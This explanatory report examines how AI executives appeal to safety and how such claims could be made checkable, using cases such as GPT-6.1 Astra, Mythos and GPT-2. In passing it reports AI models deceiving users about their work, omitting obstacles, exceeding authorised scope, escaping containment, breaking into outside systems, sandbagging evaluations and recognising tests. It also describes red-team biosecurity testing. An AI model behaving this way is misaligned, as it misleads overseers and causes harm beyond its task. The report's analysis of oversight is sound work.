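# Making AI executives' appeals to safety checkable

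## How AI executives use safety to justify decisions

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and Nvidia sells the industry its chips. The people who run these companies have considerable freedom to decide when to release a new system, who may use it and how quickly to build the next one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the heads of all the leading labs have "extensive authority over model releases".

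AI executives often give safety as the reason when they defend a contested decision in public. Safety can mean stopping criminals from using AI to break into computers or make biological weapons, or keeping AI systems from doing harmful things that nobody asked them to do. Some executives also include the political danger that one company or government might end up controlling the most powerful systems. In this report, an *appeal to safety* is any public statement that gives safety as the reason for a decision.

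Outsiders find these appeals hard to judge because the company usually holds most of the evidence, and the decision usually affects its business as well as the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation draw accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", the charge that a company wants rules because they will protect it from competitors. Listeners need firmer evidence than their impression of the speaker's character to choose between the accusation and the stated reason.

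### Five kinds of decision

The simplest case is a company that holds back a model, the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Under Project Glasswing (2026), Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

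A second decision is whether to publish *model weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone needs to run it. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet archived by AGORA, describes the weights as "the most essential part of an AI system". Once a company publishes them, anyone can download, modify and run the model, and the company cannot take it back. Executives often call this "open source". In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

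In that letter, Zuckerberg reserved the option of keeping models closed. He did not announce that Meta was closing them, though people sometimes remember it that way. He named no model that Meta would keep closed and no test for deciding, and in the same paragraph he wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back, which was a reasonable guess given the letter's ambiguity.

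Executives also appeal to safety to justify slowing down. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a September essay, Amodei argued that companies must slow down now because AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in an incident at OpenAI had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, paired that statement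 with reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

AI executives also appeal to safety to justify continuing to build AI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January to describe how its models should behave, explains why the company builds a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than developers who care less about safety. Anthropic therefore gives safety as its reason both for building AI and for building it more slowly. Amodei sees no conflict, because by "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, while training continues.

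Finally, executives cite safety when they support or oppose a law. By mid-July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), had each published a proposal for regulating the most capable models. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) compared the three. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, beginning with voluntary reviews. Altman preferred an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. In August Zuckerberg argued against policies that slow American releases "even by a month", saying that foreign models would race ahead. He also warned that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralised power without checks. None of the four was speaking about a particular bill, so it was not yet known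 how each would respond to one.

### One word for opposite decisions

These positions clashed publicly in the summer of 2026. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), reduced the dispute to whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that open models give cybersecurity defenders more tools. Amodei was asking for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models. Altman, whose company sells closed models, backed investment in open ones and also talked with the White House about an emergency brake.

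Anthropic and Zuckerberg both accept that advanced models are good at finding flaws in software, but they drew opposite conclusions about who should have them. Anthropic reasoned that attackers could exploit flaws faster if everyone had such a model, so defenders should get access first. Zuckerberg reasoned that wide access would let many more people find and repair flaws, making software more secure over time. He also called labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario" for human control of AI, even if a lab might "rationalize" the practice as responsible.

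Zuckerberg and Anthropic disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zuckerberg also wanted the government to see new models while they are still in training, and allowed that it might need "some period of advantage" in using them. Anthropic presented its restricted release as a step towards releasing later models more widely. Much of their disagreement is about how long attackers have after a new model appears before defenders catch up. People could collect evidence on that, but they can't do so for "safety" until someone specifies which danger is meant and over what period.

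People have cited safety to defend releasing a model and withholding one, speeding up development and slowing it down, and lobbying for a law and against one. If a company says only that it acted "for safety", a listener can't tell which of these it did. Because the statement is compatible with all of them, no later event can show it to be wrong.

Executives can cite safety for opposite decisions without anyone lying, just as a doctor can prescribe rest for one patient and exercise for another, both for their health, and change a prescription when the patient's condition changes. But a doctor can also name the illness being treated. When an executive reverses a decision, it is useful to ask whether the earlier statement was specific enough for others to see what had changed.

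Anthropic at least partly reversed course within about two months. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, describing it as "made safe for general use". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had at first deemed Mythos too dangerous to release. Anthropic pointed to added safeguards as the difference. These send questions on some topics to a less capable model, and outsiders can at least try to get past them. That leaves open whether the safeguards were good enough and whether they were the whole reason for the new decision.

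Meta's case leaves less to examine. In August 2026, a year after his letter about being careful, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He said open source counters centralisation, which he considered bad for safety, but he gave an organisational reason for the timing, which was that Meta's new AI division was "up and running". Releasing only "some" models is consistent with being "careful". But Zuckerberg had never specified the novel safety concerns, so readers of both texts cannot tell whether Meta had resolved them, had found them smaller than expected or had set them aside.

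### What companies publish and who examines it

Most of the usable detail is in documents that few people read, and these mostly concern *frontier models*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of pledges that companies signed at the summit, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the most advanced models change, a frontier model of 2024 may no longer be one now.

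A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a particular model and what the tests found. The card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, signs that the model might act against its instructions, and many other topics, and it includes some results from outside testers. But Anthropic wrote the card and chose what to include in it.

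The system card describes one model under the company's *safety framework*, a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The most important part of a framework is its *thresholds*, the test results or levels of capability at which the company must act. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

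Anthropic wrote in a footnote in the same card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". No published rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, so the decision was discretionary. This doesn't discredit the decision, but it means that outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and cannot use the policy to check it.

A *voluntary pledge* is a public promise that no law required the company to make. It can still be exact enough for anyone to see when the company breaks it, though some pledges are too vague to check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump called the most recent pledge "morally binding", although it created no new regulatory requirements.

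Outsiders examine this material in two ways. For a *scorecard*, they grade companies from public documents alone. For an *audit*, an independent party examines information that the public cannot see. Someone compiling a scorecard can establish that Anthropic published a system card and that it reports tests for biological weapons. It takes an auditor to find out whether Anthropic ran those tests as described or left out an awkward result. People can easily confuse the two when a company announces that outsiders have "assessed" it. Promises of outside scrutiny date back to at least July 2023, when the Associated Press reported, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of that year's pledges called for third-party oversight.

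### The collective pledges, 2023 to 2026

Companies have made four prominent sets of joint promises. The second, on deceptive AI content in elections, was launched at the Munich Security Conference (2024). *Global*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the companies behind it.

| Date | Pledge | Original signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
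| 16 February 2024 | AI Elections Accord, Munich | All seven signatories of July 2023, plus Adobe, Arm, ElevenLabs, IBM, LinkedIn, McAfee, Nota, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, TrendMicro, Truepic, X |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | All seven signatories of July 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
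| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), xAI (Elon Musk) |

The British government had added more organisations to the Seoul list by 7 February 2025, according to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all four sets of promises. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft signed the first three but not the last. Readers can now compare more than three years of promises by the four companies that signed every set with what those companies did, which is a better basis for judging them than anyone's tone of voice at a White House meeting.

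When an executive gives safety as the reason for a decision, which parts of the statement can be checked, and by whom? When outsiders compared the earlier pledges with what the companies did, what did they find? What would an executive have to say at the time of a decision so that others could later find out if the stated reason was false?

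## The separate claims inside an appeal to safety

An executive who says that a company withheld a model because it was unsafe is making three claims. The *hazard claim* is that the model, or a possible use of it, is dangerous in a specified way. The *effect claim* is that withholding the model lowers the risk compared with some alternative, such as releasing it on schedule. The *motive claim* is that the company withheld it for safety reasons rather than because of cost, bad publicity or a rival's launch date.

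Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. People can check a hazard claim by testing the model. Checking an effect claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which means knowing what rivals sell, what attackers already have and what the company still does with the model in private. Testing the model can't show how a few people reached a decision, so checking a motive claim requires evidence from their records and memories.

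One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and withholds the model. The hazard claim is true. But if a rival's equally capable model is free to download, the effect claim may be false, because anyone who wants the help can get it there. And if the company had already dropped the model because it was too expensive to run, the motive claim is false. A company with faulty tests can sincerely withhold a harmless model for safety, in which case the motive claim is true but the hazard claim is false. A company that delays a dangerous model only because its data centre isn't finished may still lower the risk, even though safety wasn't its motive.

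### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, at the beginning of September 2026. In October it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, built to handle complex tasks with less human supervision. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled that release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper the reasons in an interview.

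*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Journal's phrase "higher levels of deception" and explains that it referred to the model trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. The model also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

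This is a much better hazard claim than "we acted for safety" because it includes two specific faults and a comparison model, and the comparison could have had the opposite result. But the Journal did not name the two evaluations, as Kanchwala pointed out, and the accounts of its article give no scores.

OpenAI had published scores of this kind for GPT-6 Astra weeks before. One test grew out of a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Testers gave a model a difficult or impossible task and watched whether it went after targets it had no permission to touch. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the commercial product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about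 half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a chapter on deceiving users, which includes a coding test and a test using a broken search tool.

So OpenAI had suitable tests and a published baseline, and could have printed GPT-6.1's results beside the baseline. Without those results, readers can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 did. If the 0% test was one of the two Jain meant, a single run in which GPT-6.1 overstepped would have made it "worse" than its predecessor. A rate near Sol's 48% would also have counted as "worse", but would have been far more alarming.

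The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published several responses in its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision as a sign that companies will hold back a model that does badly in safety testing. But Barez had to offer an interpretation when asked what "staying in scope and authorisation" meant, because OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and wanted government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold a model that "has not met its safety threshold", but that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

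All three approved of the decision, but none of them had tested the model. Their approval therefore doesn't confirm that the model failed its tests, though it is easy to read that way. Baronchelli judged that a company should withhold a model that fails its tests, and almost nobody would disagree, but Baronchelli had to rely on OpenAI's word for whether this model had failed and by how much.

Outsiders can check safety claims better when a company gives them access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio asked the model for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. For some of these tests, OpenAI switched off a separate layer of filters so that SecureBio could see how the model behaved without them. An early version rarely refused.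 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every version had refused throughout. Readers of the report learn what the testers asked for, which safeguards were running and what changed afterwards, but they have no comparable information about the model that OpenAI cancelled.

The effect claim was harder to assess, partly because OpenAI did not say what it was comparing the cancellation with. It could have meant a full October release, a release to a few customers, or a release with tighter controls on outside tools. Compared with the first, cancelling plainly kept the model away from the public's files and accounts. It did less to prevent the kind of accident OpenAI had been having, because a company can have that sort of accident with a model it never sells. By Kanchwala's account, two OpenAI models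 had escaped containment since July and reached the open internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI also planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's article. A base model is the model before the later training that shapes how the finished product behaves. If that later training caused the deception, the research may pose little of the same risk. But if the fault was already in the base model, OpenAI planned to keep working with a model that had it, though it also promised stronger monitoring.

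The remaining claim, that safety was the motive, is vague until it is restated as a claim that OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 if the model had passed the two evaluations. Other explanations are possible. OpenAI had spent the summer apologising for its models' break-ins and could not risk another. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so skipping an update did not leave OpenAI without a recent model. On the other hand, OpenAI gave up a launch that it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. None of these facts shows which reason was decisive.

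The closest thing to a test came in November. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to be similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what people intend), but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary, quotes the finding, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the behaviour on a separate page as "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had cancelled one model partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released another that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of reporting.

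These decisions may well be consistent, because GPT-6.1 also had the scope problem and GPT-6.2's lapse may have been much milder. But a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times without knowing GPT-6.1's scores and the pass mark. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so a similar score may be less reassuring than it looks. Barez had argued in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared doesn't show that the fault has gone.

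It is not hard to describe observations that could have counted against each claim, but outsiders could not have made most of them.

| Claim | What it comes to for GPT-6.1 Astra | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model oversteps its authorised scope and misreports its work more than GPT-6 Astra does | Someone reruns the two evaluations and GPT-6.1 does as well as GPT-6 Astra, or better |
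| Effect | People are safer than they would have been after an October release | The base model causes similar accidents inside OpenAI, or customers switch to products with the same faults |
| Motive | OpenAI would have released the model if it had passed | Dated records show that OpenAI dropped the release before it had the results, or OpenAI releases a later model that does equally badly on both evaluations |

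### GPT-2, where the company reported back

OpenAI had withheld a model before, and that time it later published its findings. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full one, citing concerns about malicious applications. The announcement was more careful than the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often remember OpenAI using. It listed specific misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI also wrote that other researchers would be able to reproduce the work and that it was not sure its decision was right.

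Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The accompanying post reported on the predictions. In a survey run with researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for things like spam.

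The hazard claim was half right. GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had feared, but OpenAI did not find people using it that way. That is not enough to call the whole episode a false alarm, because for most of those months people could get only the smaller models. But in August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone determined to misuse a model of that size could have had one from then on, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November.

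Gokaslan and Cohen's copy also weakened the effect claim. Withholding the model could give people a few months to prepare, which was roughly OpenAI's stated purpose, but it could not stop the capability from spreading. Neither this finding nor the evidence about spam shows why OpenAI held the model back, so neither can confirm or refute critics' suspicion at the time that it was a publicity stunt.

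### What outsiders could check about Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main claim about the danger was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in important software without human help. Outsiders could check much of this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and found it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

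Most of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic published hashes for some of them instead of the details. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. Once the software's owners have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can release its report, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the report existed in April. A company can therefore withhold dangerous details and still let others check later that it had them.

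Other hazard claims about Mythos concerned the model's own behaviour. The website NCT reviewed Anthropic's system card and picked out findings that early versions had escaped from secured test environments and deliberately scored low on evaluations. Outsiders could not repeat those tests without the early versions. They could look for similar behaviour in later models, but finding it would not confirm what Anthropic had seen in the spring.

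Nobody could directly test the prediction that a general release would help attackers before defenders had caught up, because the outcome depends on how quickly thousands of companies repair their software and on what attackers can already do. In April, the security company AISLE offered some evidence against the prediction. When it gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models that anyone can download, several found flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If attackers already had most of the capability, withholding Mythos achieved less. But AISLE had told the small models where to look, and finding the right few lines among millions is a large part of the work. Its result therefore weakens the effect claim a little and leaves the hazard claim mostly intact.

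### The argument from self-interest

Many critics go straight to the motive. Judd Legum, who writes the newsletter Popular Information, put the suspicion into a headline: "Is AI safety a smokescreen?" Dave Karpf made a fuller argument in September 2026, in response to Amodei's essay on slowing AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake and is currently winning the AI race.
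2. Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does.
3. Amodei's concern for safety gives way when it conflicts with the company's commercial ambitions.
4. When an industry oversees itself, it ends up controlling its overseers.
5. So Amodei and the other executives should not be the ones who set the pace.

The claim about money is well supported. Karpf cites Anthropic's preparations to go public, two profitable quarters in a row, and a potential market the company estimates at $30 trillion.

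It is less clear that the proposals favour Anthropic in particular. As Karpf notes, Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of the companies that would supposedly lose out, both responded favourably to them. All three companies might gain at the expense of smaller ones that can't afford the testing, but that would be an advantage for large AI companies in general.

Karpf's evidence that commerce comes first is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This counts against Amodei only if going public makes AI more dangerous, for instance because shareholders would press for faster releases. Delay is also an odd test of sincerity, because Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei even though Altman put off OpenAI's share sale that month and gave safety as the reason.

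The point about self-regulation is the strongest of the four, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Karpf compares Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Auditors who depend on a company for their income can fail even if its chief executive means well.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, writing "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." Karpf's conclusion is about who should hold power, and it would hold even if Amodei were proven sincere. To call the appeal to safety a smokescreen, a critic needs the further premise that the company would have said the same thing if there had been no danger, and showing that the company profits from saying it is not enough to establish that.

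Defenders of the companies reasonably reply that mixed motives are normal. Baronchelli compared OpenAI's decision to that of a carmaker whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker that recalls its cars avoids lawsuits as well as deaths, and nobody asks it to prove that it was thinking only of the deaths. If a motive claim means that safety was the only consideration, it is nearly always false and hardly worth investigating. It is much more useful to ask whether the company would have decided differently if its tests had gone well.

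A claim about a hazard can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests, so it should be judged on evidence about the hazard. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its models are extraordinarily powerful. The AI Security Institute tested one and found that it was unusually powerful. Anthropic's interest was a good reason to want the test, but it had no bearing on what the results showed.

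Self-interest also doesn't help explain why a company made a particular safety decision, because it can explain the opposite decision equally well. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it saw no need for a slowdown of its own because its safeguards were already good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A cynic can say that OpenAI paused to look responsible to investors and that Anthropic carried on to show them growth. The cynic could have used the same two explanations if Anthropic had paused and OpenAI had carried on.

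None of these replies helps much when the company has withheld the evidence, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1's scores. Listeners then have only the company's word, and how much weight they should give it depends on how readily the company would have said the same thing if it were false. The critics have a point here, because a company's interests can affect which tests it runs and which results it mentions, even if every number it publishes is accurate.

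### Where evidence about motives has come from

The public has occasionally found out why an AI company did something, mostly through lawsuits, leaks and people who left. The best-documented example comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original mission. OpenAI responded in March by publishing some of the founders' old emails.

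When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world, as part of a mission to benefit humanity. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk, a fellow co-founder, and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because someone unscrupulous could use what it had published to build an unsafe system. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

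The email supports the cynics by showing that OpenAI's openness had a practical motive, which the launch announcement left out. But Sutskever was also giving safety as a reason for secrecy in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect and three years before it withheld GPT-2, so it is hard to maintain that OpenAI thought up the safety argument later to cover a commercial decision. The email still doesn't establish why OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit when it chose which emails to publish.

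Former employees are another source. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The statement carries some weight because Leike had inside knowledge of the company and gave up a senior job there. But Leike had also lost arguments about the company's priorities, and was describing a pattern over several years. Such testimony can make listeners more doubtful about a company's next appeal to safety, but it cannot show why the company made a particular decision.

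The useful records for GPT-6.1 Astra would be the dates on the two sets of test results, the date someone took the model off the October schedule, and any messages the people involved in the decision sent each other between those dates.

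## What makes a claim falsifiable, verifiable or credible

OpenAI's stated reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was specific enough to be wrong, but outsiders had to decide whether to believe it without being able to check it. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. It is *verifiable* if a named party can obtain evidence about whether it is true. It is *credible* if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false.

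A claim can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a company says that a prototype failed 40 of 200 safety tests last spring, and that it has since deleted the prototype and the logs. The claim is falsifiable because anyone watching the tests could have counted a different number of failures. But it is not verifiable, because outsiders can no longer get evidence about it, and it is not credible, because the company could have said it just as easily if the prototype had passed.

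Suppose a company says that some prompt would get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A tester with access to the model can verify this by finding such a prompt, but no number of failed attempts would refute it, since the next prompt might work. The claim also isn't credible if the company wants its models to seem powerful and would say the same about any of them.

Finally, an engineer might resign, give up shares worth several million dollars, and say only that the work no longer feels right. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this claim, and nobody can inspect the feeling. But the resignation makes the claim more credible, because few people would give up that much money to report a discomfort they didn't have.

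### What an observation could count against

The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate scientific theories from other kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his favourite contrast, between Einstein's general relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis. General relativity predicted that the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars by a different amount than Newtonian mechanics predicted, so Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. Popper thought that psychoanalysis could not be contradicted in this way. If one man drowns a child and another saves a child from drowning, a psychoanalyst can attribute the drowning to repression and the rescue to sublimation, so neither act counts against the theory.

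"We did it for safety" is unfalsifiable when a company could say it whether it released a model or withheld it. But Popper did not think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and he allowed that people could make them testable later, as astronomers did with Copernicus's sun-centred universe. An executive's vague worry about a new model may be a reasonable start. It becomes testable when somebody works out what the model would have to do to show that the worry was mistaken.

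Popper also noticed that some claims are easy to refute and others are easy to confirm. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find a unicorn doesn't refute "unicorns exist". Likewise, one successful break-in refutes an assurance that a model will never do something dangerous, but no number of failed break-ins refutes a warning that it can. A company can make its warning falsifiable by stating a rate, for example that the model attacks forbidden targets in at least a tenth of its attempts on a named test.

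Even a claim with a number in it can't be tested on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that a prediction always rests on background assumptions as well as on the theory. When the prediction fails, people have to decide which of these to give up, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls "holist underdetermination".

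AI evaluations rely on many background assumptions. Suppose an outsider reran OpenAI's two evaluations and GPT-6.1 did well. The model might be fine. But the outsider might have tested a later version or left on a filter that OpenAI had switched off, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that either can change the result. The model might also have recognised the test and behaved better as a result. OpenAI could appeal to any of the last three explanations and keep its original claim.

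Popper accepted that scientists add new explanations all the time when results contradict their theories, but he asked whether the new explanation led to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. But Popper thought that Marxists had explained away the survival of capitalism without predicting anything further. A company that attributes a good result to the filter makes a testable claim, as the astronomers did, because anyone with access can switch the filter off and see whether the fault returns. If the company says only that the danger is of a kind that tests don't capture, nobody can check its claim.

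### Evidence that somebody can get

Knowing what would count against a claim is of little use to people who can't check for it. Brundage, Avin and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, universities and policy institutes took up this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. The evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely, which is a much lower bar than mathematical proof.

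The claim about the nerve agent doesn't meet their definition because it isn't falsifiable, even though a tester could show that it was true. The definition seems too strict for warnings. If a tester finds the prompt, the danger is real, and it hardly matters that a failed search wouldn't have disproved the claim.

Brundage and colleagues listed the kinds of claim that AI developers make. One is a promise to follow data-use rules that the developer has already specified. An examiner with the right records could compare those rules with what the developer did. Another is a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say which records would help an examiner check that. The group complained that claims about AI are "often too vague to be assessed" from the limited information available to the public. They also thought that a specific code of conduct could earn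 more trust than an abstract one because it is more falsifiable, even though critics could more easily show that the company had broken it.

Whether a claim is verifiable also depends on who is trying to verify it. A university researcher may understand a claim about a large model but lack the computing power to test it. A regulator may be able to demand logs that a customer will never see. Calling a claim verifiable is therefore incomplete without saying who can verify it.

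An argument also has to connect the evidence to the claim. Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method from aviation and nuclear safety that separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument linking them. For GPT-6.1, the claim was that OpenAI should not release the model, and the evidence was two disappointing evaluations. What was missing was an argument for why doing worse on those evaluations meant that customers would come to harm. Publishing the scores would have supplied the evidence but not the argument, which was roughly Andrea Baronchelli's point about the announcement.

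The group admitted in a footnote that "Not all important claims admit verification", and wanted governments and standards bodies to work on developers' incentives as well. In appeals to safety, a claim about motive, or about what rivals would have done otherwise, may be important but impossible to verify, so a listener who believed only verified claims would have to ignore some true warnings.

### How far a statement should move a listener

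When the evidence is out of reach, a listener can still ask how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose that an executive says safety was decisive in withholding a model, and that a listener starts out thinking this is as likely as not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

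The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose companies made 200 decisions to withhold a model, and 100 were really about safety. They gave a vague safety reason for 90 of those 100 decisions and for 60 of the others. Of the 150 decisions with a vague safety reason, 90 were really about safety, so a listener who hears such a reason should be 60% confident that it is genuine.

Now suppose companies publish failing test results in 50 of the genuine cases and 5 of the others. A listener who sees such results should be about 91% confident that the case is genuine, because 50 of the 55 cases with published failures are.

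| What the company does | Chance if safety was decisive | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a vague safety reason | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Publishes failing tests | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 53% |

The last column is for a cynic whose starting estimate is 10%. The vague reason barely changes that estimate, but the published tests raise it above 50%. So people who disagree about a company's character can still agree on which statements should change their minds, and by roughly how much.

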